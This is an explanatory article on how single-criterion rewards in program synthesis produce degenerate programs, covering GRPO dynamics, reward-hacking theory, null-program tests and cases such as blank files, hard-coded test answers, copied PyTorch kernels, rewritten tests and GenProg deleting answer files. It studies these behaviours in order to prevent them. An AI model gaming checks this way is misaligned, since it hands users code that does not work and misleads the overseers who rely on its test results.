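# Degenerate Outputs from Single-Criterion Reward in Program Synthesis, and How to Prevent Them

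## Program generators, rewards and degenerate programs

Program synthesis means automatically constructing programs from a statement of what they should do. The statement may be a logical formula, a set of example inputs with their correct outputs, a description in plain language, or a program with parts missing. Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, call this statement the user intent and say it is often the hardest part of the task to get right.

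Early systems used theorem provers to derive a program from a precise specification. Most current systems instead use a language model or a search procedure to write candidate programs, and an automatic check to accept or reject them. *Narcissus* (2026), a paper on synthesis from examples, points out that checking a candidate takes little computation, but finding one that passes is hard because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their size.

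A *program generator* is any model or procedure that writes candidate programs, and a *criterion* is one automatic check on them, such as "compiles" or "passes the tests". When a generator learns from a single criterion that is easy to meet, its output can shift towards programs that meet the criterion but do almost nothing, such as empty files, one-line stubs and web pages that display nothing. This shift is called *collapse*, and the measured reward can keep rising while it happens.

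### Three ways a check shapes a generator

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by trial and reward. *Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Wang, Zhangzeng and colleagues, 2024) describes how this applies to code. The model, also called the *policy*, writes a program one token (a word fragment or symbol) at a time and usually receives a reward only when the program is complete. A *single-criterion reward* depends on one criterion alone. According to *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023), CompCoder rewarded code that compiled and penalised code that did not, and CodeRL went further by rewarding code that passed unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program's behaviour.

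Retraining on filtered samples is simpler. The generator writes many programs, a filter discards those that fail, and ordinary training continues on the survivors. In *RepoST* (2025), for example, a model wrote several candidates for each missing function in a code repository, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the candidates that passed their tests, together with the original human-written functions. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, express the effect of such a filter as a reweighting:

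$$q(c \mid x) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\, r(x,c)}{Z(x)}$$

Here p is the probability that the current generator writes program c for task x, r is the probability that the filter accepts it, and Z rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The next generator learns to imitate q. Suppose that of 100 samples, 70 crash, 20 run but give wrong answers, 5 are correct and 5 are blank. A filter that accepts any program that runs without error keeps 30. The shares of correct and blank programs both rise from 5% to about 17%.

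Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs, scores each one, and builds the next generation by changing those that score well. PushGP, the system that Hernandez and colleagues tested, evolves 1,000 programs over 1,200 generations and scores them on input-output examples. The changes need not be random. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) describes a line of work in which language models supply the programs, an evaluator scores them, and a genetic algorithm or similar strategy directs the search.

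These methods differ a lot in how much compute they need and how quickly they change the generator, but none of them pushes the generator towards a quality that the criterion does not measure.

### From parsing to doing what was asked

Criteria for programs can be ranked roughly from weak to strong: the program parses (its text follows the language's grammar), compiles, runs without an error, prints something, passes a set of tests, and does what the user asked.

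Suppose the task is to read a line of whole numbers and print their sum. In the two tests, the input `1 2 3` should give `6`, and the input `4 5` should give `9`. Each Python program below gets a little further than the one above it.

| Last check it passes | Program | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| none | `print(sum(map(int, input().split()))` | A closing bracket is missing |
| parses | `return sum(map(int, input().split()))` | Python's parser accepts a `return` outside a function, but its compiler does not |
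| compiles | `print(sum(input().split()))` | It crashes, because it tries to add up pieces of text |
| runs without error | `total = sum(map(int, input().split()))` | It computes the sum and never prints it |
| prints something | `print("Sum:", sum(map(int, input().split())))` | The extra word makes both tests fail |
| passes the tests | `print(sum(set(map(int, input().split()))))` | It drops repeated numbers, so `2 2` gives 2 |
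| does what was asked | `print(sum(map(int, input().split())))` | Nothing |

Researchers who build rewards from these steps use much the same order. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, separate programs by whether they parse, run, print anything and pass tests. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, start one step earlier, by checking whether the model's answer contains a program. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, also tried two checks that fit the order less neatly: static checking, in which a tool looks for undefined names, unreachable code and similar defects without running the program, and similarity to a reference solution.

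No finite set of tests can cover the last row of the table. Tests only sample a program's behaviour, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that a reward based on tests guarantees nothing about cases the tests leave out. The program that drops repeated numbers would earn full reward until someone added a test containing a repeated number.

The gap between writing valid code and solving the problem depends on the generator and the task. Sijwali and Saha ran three small open models from 2023 and 2024 on competition-style problems. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B wrote valid Python for 83.4% of the problems and passed all tests on 14.3%. CodeLlama-7B did so for 48.9% and 7.6%, and StarCoder2-7B for 20.2% and 1.3%. About 60% of the failures were wrong outputs, and about 25% were programs that printed nothing. Only about 5% were crashes, so for generators like these, running without error is a very different criterion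 from solving the problem.

### Degenerate programs

A *degenerate program* satisfies the criterion while doing little or none of the task. If the task is to sum a line of numbers, the simplest example is a blank file. A blank file is valid Python, so it parses, compiles and runs without error.

A function that contains only `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing, meets the same three criteria and also looks like the beginning of an answer:

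```python
def total(numbers):
    pass
```

A constant answer gets further:

```python
print(6)
```

This program prints something and passes the first of the two tests. If `1 2 3` were the only test, it would pass the whole suite.

The fourth case takes the crashing program from the table and wraps it so that every error disappears:

```python
try:
    print(sum(input().split()))
except Exception:
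    pass
```

The addition still fails on any line that contains a number. Python then jumps to the `except` branch, does nothing there and exits normally. This program is harder to spot than the others because it has a plausible length and contains all the right operations.

Whether a program is degenerate depends on the criterion as well as the program. The blank file is degenerate under "runs without error" but simply fails under "prints something". A program can also be wrong without being degenerate. The silent program in the table did the actual work and lacks only one `print`, which a programmer could add in seconds. The boundary is a matter of degree, but clear cases do occur in training. In *Agnostics*, a system for training models in less common programming languages, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) tried giving some reward to code that ran without errors but printed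 the wrong output. The models were very likely to exploit this, for instance with empty programs. When the team instead gave partial reward for passing the public tests, models hard-coded the answers to those tests.

Tampering with the tests is a different failure. A tampering program interferes with the machinery that judges it, for example by overwriting the file of expected outputs or ending the test process with a success code before any comparison takes place. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) cites a classification that likewise lists "specification gaming" and "reward tampering" as separate categories. A degenerate program, such as a blank file, leaves the checker alone. The checker works as designed and correctly reports that the file ran without error. To prevent tampering, the designer has to isolate the checker from the code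 it runs, but a blank file will still pass until the criterion itself is improved.

### How GRPO turns a check into an update

*Agnostics* and several of the other systems above train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The company DeepSeek later used GRPO to train the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where the reward for competition programming came from predefined test cases.

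For each prompt, the policy writes a group of G programs, and the reward function gives each program a reward r. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for every program in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The advantage is the program's reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes the program's tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Clipping limits the size of each change. The older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) uses a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory and compute that the second model would need.

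With a pass-or-fail reward, if a share p of the group passes, each passing program has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each failing one has −√(p/(1−p)). When four programs out of eight pass, the advantages are +1 and −1. When only one of eight passes, it gets about +2.65 and the others about −0.38, so the update strongly reinforces a rare success. When all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that a group with uniform rewards therefore adds nothing to the update, however many of its answers were wrong.

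Suppose a weak generator makes eight attempts at the summing task, of which seven crash and one is a blank file. All eight fail under a reward for passing the tests, so the policy doesn't change. If the reward is instead for running without error, the blank file gets an advantage of +2.65. Short programs are more likely to earn this reward, since each additional line is another chance to crash.

*Kevin* (2025) describes a similar case in training models to write fast code for graphics processors. The early, smaller models often copied the existing implementation they were supposed to replace, or wrapped it in a `try` statement. According to the paper, honest attempts failed, so the copies were probably the only answers with a positive reward, and dividing by the standard deviation then amplified them. The first remedy was a stronger base model, which helped, though stronger models still produced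 programs that left the hard part of the task undone.

The advantage does not keep the policy near its starting point, so many training runs add a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty compares the policy with a *reference model*, usually the generator as it was before reinforcement learning. Training computes how probable each sampled text is under both models. The penalty is zero while they agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on text that the reference model would rarely produce. A fixed weight sets how large the penalty is for a given departure. PPO-style training usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO subtracts it from the training objective for the same purpose. The penalty lowers the score of a generator that seldom wrote blank files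 before training but starts to write them all the time. How well this protects against degenerate programs depends on the weight, because the best policy under the combined reward and penalty is a reweighted version of the reference model. Some teams omit the penalty, as *Agnostics* does.

### Why anyone uses weak checks

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to reward a program merely for running or compiling, the most obvious being that simpler checks take less time and effort. A parser needs a fraction of a second and no special precautions, while testing means running unknown code, most of it faulty. A single training run of *Agnostics* may test 150,000 programs, each on several inputs, and Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues had to guard against infinite loops, compilers that never finish and programs that print gigabytes of text. Ouyang and colleagues found that training two conventional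 language models with a test-based reward took 2.06 and 1.93 times as long as with the lightest checks. For the two diffusion models in their study, which refine a whole text in steps and are already slow, the choice of check hardly affected the time.

Many tasks also come without tests, and writing good ones can take as much thought as writing the program. In *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues designed their reward to handle tasks with and without unit tests. When tests are available, the reward has four levels, from a compile error up to passing every test. When they are missing, it falls back to a weak single-criterion reward of +1 for code that compiles and −1 for code that does not.

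The most interesting reason to use a weaker check is that a strict one gives little signal when almost nothing passes. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes a general trade-off: running the code gives the most faithful reward but often a sparse one, while substitutes that take less compute give a signal more often but may have little to do with correct behaviour. The problem is acute in GRPO because the advantages are all zero when every program in a group gets the same reward. Jing and colleagues began with a model that solved 11.1% of their performance-programming tasks, and they note that the policy learns least when training is hardest. A weaker check splits these uniform groups into better and worse programs, so that training can begin.

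Weak checks sometimes perform well too. In experiments by Ouyang and colleagues, static checking beat the test-based reward on at least three of five benchmarks for three of the four models. But their static checker gives a graded score over many kinds of defect, which is much more informative than checking only whether a program parses or runs, so the result lends little support to those simpler criteria.

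The argument from missing signal is also weaker than it sounds. *Agnostics* used an all-or-nothing reward, 1 for matching every example and 0 otherwise, and its models began to learn from a starting accuracy as low as 0.09%, or about one correct program in 1,100. With groups of 32, if successes were spread evenly over the problems, roughly one group in 35 would contain a correct program, and that program would have an advantage of about 5.6. A strong criterion can therefore be enough on its own even when success is very rare, provided that some programs are correct and there is enough computing power to generate the many groups that contain none.

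## Why an easy criterion selects short and empty programs

An easy criterion such as "runs without an error" provides a frequent training signal, but useless programs also satisfy the criterion, and the shortest ones do so most reliably.

### Every passing program earns the same reward

Suppose a generator writes two programs for the summing task, a blank file and the correct one-line solution. Both run without an error, so both get a reward of 1. A filter keeps both, and GRPO gives them the same advantage. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with any reward that is a single number, a program with a higher reward gets a higher advantage within its group, whatever its other qualities.

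When blank and correct programs earn equal rewards, their ratio stays the same if the next generator copies the survivors exactly. But if blank files become more common for some other reason, such as chance in the sampling or a lower risk of crashing, no later update reverses the change. Once every program in a group passes, all the advantages are zero. A generator that writes only blank files therefore earns a perfect reward and gets no training signal to change.

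Evolutionary search has the same weakness. If a random change deletes the line that computes the sum, the file still runs and keeps the maximum score, so the damaged program is as likely to have descendants as the original.

### Each extra line is another chance to fail

Short programs are more likely to run than long ones. Suppose each line has an independent chance e of containing an error that stops the program. A program of L lines then runs with probability (1−e)^L. With e = 2%, a one-line program runs 98% of the time, a ten-line program 82% and a fifty-line program 36%.

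Take a generator that starts with 5% one-line programs, 45% ten-line programs and 50% fifty-line programs. In each round a filter discards the programs that crash, and retraining makes the generator reproduce the survivors' mix of lengths. After t rounds, the share of programs with L lines is

$$s_t(L) = \frac{s_0(L)\,(1-e)^{tL}}{\sum_{K} s_0(K)\,(1-e)^{tK}}$$

where s₀ is the starting share and the sum runs over the three lengths. In the first round, the surviving one-line programs make up 0.05 × 0.98 = 4.9% of all samples, the ten-line programs 36.8% and the fifty-line programs 18.2%. Together that is 59.9%, and dividing by this total gives the first new mix.

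| Rounds | 1 line | 10 lines | 50 lines | Average length | Programs that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 45% | 50% | 29.6 lines | 60% |
| 1 | 8% | 61% | 30% | 21.4 lines | 69% |
| 5 | 21% | 77% | 2% | 8.7 lines | 84% |
| 10 | 41% | 59% | almost none | 6.4 lines | 88% |
| 20 | 81% | 19% | almost none | 2.7 lines | 95% |

The share of programs that run rises throughout, so a graph of the reward would look like steady progress. The fifty-line programs disappear first, although they may be the only ones long enough to solve a hard task. The ten-line programs become more common for several rounds and then less common, because each round multiplies the ratio of one-line to ten-line programs by 1.2.

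This calculation assumes that the retrained generator reproduces the mix of lengths exactly and still makes errors at the same rate in new programs. The second assumption matters more. If the generator instead reproduced the surviving programs, all its programs would run after one round, and the mix would stay at 8%, 61% and 30%.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this second case. In its model, a generator produces several samples, a chooser picks one, favoring higher reward, and the next generator trains on the picks. The paper shows that this process converges to the starting distribution restricted to the samples with the highest reward. The expected exponential of the reward rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so selection stops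 when all samples have the same reward. The proof assumes that the generator can represent any distribution, fits its training data perfectly, and produces some samples with the highest reward from the start. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) finds the same limit when all choosers share the same preferences.

Real generators fall between the two cases, since training on working programs usually lowers a model's error rate. If the error rate in the example starts at 2% and halves every round, the mix settles at about 12%, 72% and 16%. Two rounds at a constant 2% would give the same result, because the drift depends on the sum of the error rates over all rounds. A generator that learns quickly therefore loses far fewer of its long programs. However, a generator can produce fewer crashing programs by writing more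 careful code or by writing less code, and the criterion rewards both equally.

Treating errors as independent is also a simplification. One misunderstanding of a library can ruin ten lines at once, and then the pass rate falls more slowly with length than the formula predicts. The direction of the effect does agree with experiment. *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) reports that when a model was rewarded only for code that compiled, most of its functions shrank to one line.

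A KL penalty limits how far such selection can move the model from its starting point. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of choosing among very many samples have the same effect as maximising the reward once with a KL penalty of weight 1/t, so each additional round is equivalent to weakening the penalty.

### How GRPO amplifies a rare pass

The length argument describes a gradual drift. GRPO can move much faster when passing programs are rare, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the earlier example, a single blank file grouped with seven crashing programs gets an advantage of about 2.65, compared with 0.875 without the division. The division triples the advantage here but only doubles it in an evenly split group, and the multiplier grows as passing programs become rarer.

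Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that repeated GRPO with a KL penalty converges to a higher probability of success than the reference model had, assuming no clipping and an exact solution of each optimisation step. Any program the criterion accepts counts as a success, even a trivial one. Mroueh's formula for the best policy multiplies the probabilities of all passing programs for a prompt by the same factor, so they keep the proportions they had in the reference model. If nine in ten of the reference model's passing programs are trivial, almost all of the trained model's programs will pass, and nine in ten of those will be trivial.

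Before training, a designer can forecast the share of degenerate programs by sampling programs from the starting model, keeping those that pass, and counting how many are degenerate. Under exact optimisation, the degenerate share of passing programs would stay the same. If the generator keeps making errors, the length effect raises it.

Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the size of the reward. Suppose a designer gives only 0.4 for compiling and a further 1.0 for a correct result, so that correctness counts most. In a group where one program compiles and seven fail, the rewards are 0.4 and seven zeros. The compiling program still gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if its reward were 1.4. A small reward for an easy step therefore has a small effect only in groups where some program earns more.

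*AMDKernelVault* (2026), a paper on training models to write code for AMD's graphics processors, used a reward with these two amounts and a bonus for speed. Early in training, most samples scored 0 or 0.4. The division turned small differences into large, unstable updates, and training broke down. The paper fixed this by subtracting the group average without dividing. With that change, the lone compiling program in the example has an advantage of 0.35, and a lone correct program has 1.23. *GARDO* (2025) reports that the same change reduced reward hacking (high reward without the intended quality) in image generators, though results for images may not apply to programs. The trivial program has a positive advantage with or without the division, so removing the division slows the drift but does not reverse it.

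### Copied kernels

The experiments in *Kevin* are a good example of rare passes. The task was to write a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor, to replace an operation in the machine-learning library PyTorch. The researchers settled on the following score for a correct kernel:

$$S = 0.3 + \frac{\text{running time of the PyTorch version}}{\text{running time of the new kernel}}$$

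An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a genuine kernel that worked but took twice as long as PyTorch scored 0.8. A program that simply called PyTorch scored higher than both, at 1.3, because it was correct and exactly as fast as PyTorch.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was one of the small models that copied PyTorch. Some answers were just an empty subclass of the reference program, which inherits all of the reference's behaviour. The researchers' explanation is that honest attempts failed and GRPO then amplified the copies. In their single-turn training, with 16 samples per task, a lone copy would get an advantage of about 3.9. They do not report an experiment that removes only GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

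*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) supports the first half of the explanation. Its models tampered with the tests, rewriting them to earn reward, when they could not earn enough by solving the tasks.

A stronger model reduces the problem because its real attempts at the task earn some of the reward. But even the Kevin researchers' stronger model, QwQ-32B, sometimes wrote kernels only for simple operations such as taking a maximum and left the compute-heavy convolutions to PyTorch. In response, the researchers gave a reward of 0 to any answer whose text contained PyTorch's own operators, `try`, `except` or `pass`. When they rewarded compiling or running as intermediate goals, the model produced kernels that compiled but were incorrect.

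Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, worked with a much more capable model. GPT-5 wrote correct kernels for 43.7% of the test problems before their training and 77.0% after it. They nevertheless identified six kinds of fake kernel:

- a direct call to the existing PyTorch operation
- a kernel that only copies the result of that operation
- a kernel that adds zeros or multiplies by ones
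- a kernel whose output the program throws away
- a kernel in a branch that never runs
- a kernel that the program defines but never calls

In all six cases, PyTorch does the actual computation. Degenerate programs have a greater advantage when a model rarely solves the task legitimately, but they can also appear when it often does. Even a strong model can benefit from a copy, because it takes little effort to write and rarely fails.

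The same selection can reduce the share of fake kernels if the reward rejects them. In *Dr. Kernel* (2026), about 20% of a model's kernels were fake at the start of training on one set of tasks. The share fell to about 3% during training with a check for fakes.

### What theory proves about incomplete rewards

"Runs without an error" is an example of a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

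$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

where J is a policy's expected reward. Let π write only blank files, and let π′ write a correct program 60% of the time and a crashing one 40% of the time. Under "runs without an error", π earns 1 and π′ earns 0.6. Under the true reward for correct programs, π earns 0 and π′ earns 0.6. One blank file is enough to show that this criterion is hackable.

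Leaving something out of a reward is not always harmful. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is safe in their sense, because it never gives a higher score to a choice of rooms that the owner considers worse. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, omissions are safe if everything omitted matters less in total than any single item that remains. The criterion "runs without an error" fails this test badly, since it omits almost everything that makes a program valuable.

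Their main theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an *open set*, meaning that they include some policy and every policy with slightly different action probabilities. On such a set, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because a policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such functions increase in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

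By contrast, they prove that every finite set of policies has a useful unhackable proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added a missing condition to this second theorem (the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line) and derived the first theorem from a more general result.

These theorems do not settle what a real program generator will do. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible programs, so the policies it can represent need not contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues show that hackability is avoidable for some infinite sets without one, but not for others. They also write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Under their definition, a single pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable, even if training would never reach either of them.

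*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues that is closer to a practitioner's concern. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and calls such a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. In the earlier example, the 100 samples were 70 crashes, 20 wrong answers, 5 correct programs and 5 blank files. Every correct program runs, so running and being correct have a positive correlation of about 0.35. A generator that writes only blank files maximises the proxy but solves nothing, while the starting generator solves 5%. A generator that writes only correct programs would also maximise the proxy, so the outcome depends on which maximum training reaches, and short programs are usually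 easier to reach.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) comes closer to explaining why the omitted qualities decline. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so the machine cannot increase them all without limit. The paper proves that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the machine could reduce an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resource to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

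The theorem applies to programs only if useful work makes the criterion harder to meet. By the length argument it does, because each line of useful work lowers the program's chance of running. In an empty program, all the work the criterion leaves out is at its minimum. This tradeoff weakens as the error rate falls, and a generator whose programs never crash gains nothing by cutting lines. The theorem therefore applies best to weak generators and long tasks.

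Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which optimising the proxy makes the person arbitrarily worse off. This result carries over less well to program synthesis, because their theorem requires that the omitted attributes can fall very low, whereas a useless program is usually worth nothing. More relevantly for training, they find that the person can avoid the loss by revising the proxy during optimisation, provided that the machine does not waste resources or move too far between revisions.

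### Testing a reward with null programs

One bad program can show that a reward is hackable, so a designer can look for such programs before training starts. A *null program* is a deliberately trivial program that the designer submits to see how much reward it gets.

Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, made this a rule after their own measures misled them. They were testing AI agents that translate database code from Oracle's system to PostgreSQL. Their rule accepts a measure f only if

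$$f(a_{\varnothing}) + \varepsilon \le f(a_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \varepsilon > 0$$

where the first agent does nothing and the second is a real agent used for reference. They also forbid any automatic optimisation against a measure that fails. Two of their measures did fail. One counted how often PostgreSQL accepted the translated code, but PostgreSQL accepts a function without checking that the things it refers to exist. About 78% of the positive verdicts proved nothing for this reason. The other compared the printed output of the two systems and gave a perfect score when both printed nothing, which was the correct output for 11 of the first 20 pieces of code. An empty translation beat the real agent on every headline measure the team had published up to then.

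For a reward that will train a generator, the procedure is as follows.

1. Write a set of null programs for each type of task. It should include a blank file, a stub, a constant answer, a program that hides all its errors and, where the task supplies existing code, a copy of that code.
2. Run them through the same reward code that training will use, on every training task.
3. Sample programs from the starting generator for the same tasks and average their rewards, counting failures.
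4. Compare each null program with that average, task by task.

GRPO gives a positive advantage to any program that scores above its group's average, so the comparison must be with the average attempt. Here are the results for the summing task, using the same 100 samples and assuming that the 20 wrong programs print something but pass neither test.

| Program | Runs without error | Prints something | Share of tests passed | Passes all tests |
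|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank file | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Function containing only `pass` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `print(6)` | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Program that hides its errors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the 100 samples | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Under the first reward, all four null programs score above the average. Under the next two, the blank file no longer does, but `print(6)` still scores well above the average. Every null program scores below the average only under the last reward.

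Comparing a program's reward with that of a correct solution would not reveal some of these problems. Suppose the reward is 0.4 for running plus 1.0 for passing all tests. A correct program earns 1.4 and a blank file earns 0.4. But the 100 samples earn only 0.17 on average, less than a blank file, so training would at first reinforce blank files.

Overall averages can also hide problems, so the fourth step examines each task separately. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) tested an agent that does nothing on τ-bench, where agents handle customers' requests. The agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In some tasks, doing nothing is close to the right answer, for instance when a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket and the agent should refuse. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found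 5 such tasks among the 115 in the retail set. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a case with a different cause, in which a scoring fault gave full credit to an agent that read a book chapter and submitted an empty summary.

If a null program passes a task, the designer can repair the check or drop the task. Tehrani and colleagues dropped evaluation problems that a program could solve by filling in a constant or doing nothing. A task where doing nothing is the correct solution can stay, but if the training set has many such tasks, the generator will learn to do nothing.

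The test also finds faults in the checking code. The benchmark used for Kevin originally ran the PyTorch version first, and the new kernel could then receive the same memory, which still held the correct answer. A kernel that computed only part of the result could therefore pass. The researchers fixed this by running the new kernel first. A null kernel that reserves memory for its output and writes nothing there would probably have exposed the fault in minutes.

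A reward can pass the test and still be unsafe, because the test covers only the null programs that someone thought to write. For example, testing a blank file would not have revealed that copying PyTorch earned 1.3 in the Kevin experiments. It helps to read the shortest and highest-scoring samples from the starting generator, add any new kind of degenerate program to the set, and repeat the test whenever the reward changes.

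## What single-criterion training has produced

Degenerate programs appeared in automatic program repair years before language models could write useful code. They appeared again when researchers rewarded small language models for code that compiled, and in 2026 in a model that builds web pages. But some larger models hardly changed under equally weak rewards. The experiments from before 2025 used generators far weaker than current models, but they include some of the most careful measurements.

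### Repair by deletion

Automatic program repair starts with a set of tests and a faulty program that fails at least one of them. The repair system tries small changes, called patches, until every test passes. GenProg, a well-known system from 2009, does this by evolutionary search, in which patched programs that pass more tests have more descendants.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, describe what happened when MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order, roughly like this:

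```python
def in_order(output):
    return all(a <= b for a, b in zip(output, output[1:]))
```

GenProg changed a sorting program so that it always returned an empty list. This passed the test because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A second condition, that the output contain the same numbers as the input, would have rejected it.

In another project, the experimenters limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time. In a third case, the fitness function compared each program's output with text files of correct answers. One program deleted the files, and every program in the population then got a perfect score. According to Lehman and colleagues, the experimenters eventually got properly repaired programs in all these cases by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

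We can't judge from these stories how common the problem was, because the paper's editors chose its 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for being surprising.

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015) is the best source on how often degenerate outputs occur. In it, Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined published patches from GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE. They applied each patch and reran the tests, calling the patch *plausible* if it gave the correct output on every test. They then checked by hand whether each plausible patch fixed the fault.

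| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Plausible, but equivalent to a deletion | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

Across the three systems, 163 of the 181 plausible patches (90%) were deletions, counting any patch that had the same effect as removing one statement or block of code, or as inserting one `return` or `exit`. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found correct patches for only two.

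Most of GenProg's patches were not even plausible, because many of the test scripts checked only the program's exit code, which is 0 if nothing went wrong, and not its output. In effect, the criterion was "runs without an error". In the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, and 137 of the 155 patches that GenProg accepted there gave wrong output. The tests for the programming language PHP had a different fault. The test script was itself a PHP program, and GenProg ran it with the patched version of PHP, so a bad patch could crash the script, and some crashes counted as a pass.

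The deletions that did pass every test had a different cause. Typically, only the failing test used the faulty feature, so removing the feature was enough. One libtiff defect was a safety check that sometimes fired when it should not. The patches removed the check, which reopened a known security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Another patch left a compression program unable to decompress ordinary files.

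The researchers built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to find out how far deletion alone could get. It removes a statement, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg and 27 for AE. It found correct patches for three, compared with two for GenProg and three for AE. Kali can therefore serve as a null-program test for a test suite. If a system that can only delete code passes the tests, passing them is weak evidence of a repair. Deleting code is occasionally right, though. For two of the three defects Kali patched correctly, the human developers' fix also just removed an `if` statement.

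Qi and colleagues then repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed each bad patch, and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, it found none, probably because GenProg can only copy and remove existing statements. A later system that could make a wider range of changes could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could do so for only 3 of those 20. Better tests eliminated the degenerate patches but could not make GenProg produce correct ones. The same limit applies to a language model that never samples a correct program.

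These counts depend on the test suites. The researchers themselves expect deletion to succeed less often where tests cover more of the faulty feature.

### Functions that compile in one line

Korbak and colleagues ran the language-model experiment with the most detailed measurements, rewarding a model for code that compiled. The model had 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and had been trained on about 713,000 short Python functions, all of which compiled. It wrote functions without any prompt, so it had no task to get right or wrong. The check used Python's own routine for recognising valid code and never ran the functions. At the start, 56% of the model's functions passed.

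The researchers then trained the model for 250 updates of 2,048 programs each, with no KL penalty. They used Reinforce, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm that makes rewarded programs more probable. The compile rate rose quickly, while the functions became much shorter and their syntax trees much smaller. A syntax tree is the parser's breakdown of a program into nested parts, so the number of nodes shows how much logic the program contains, whatever its layout. Of the 14 samples that the paper prints from this model, 11 have a one-line body. Here is a typical one:

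```python
def summary(self):
    return self._series
```

Python accepts this whether or not `_series` exists, since that only matters when the function runs.

The original model already wrote some such functions before this training. For the prompt `def close`, two of its three printed samples contained only `pass`.

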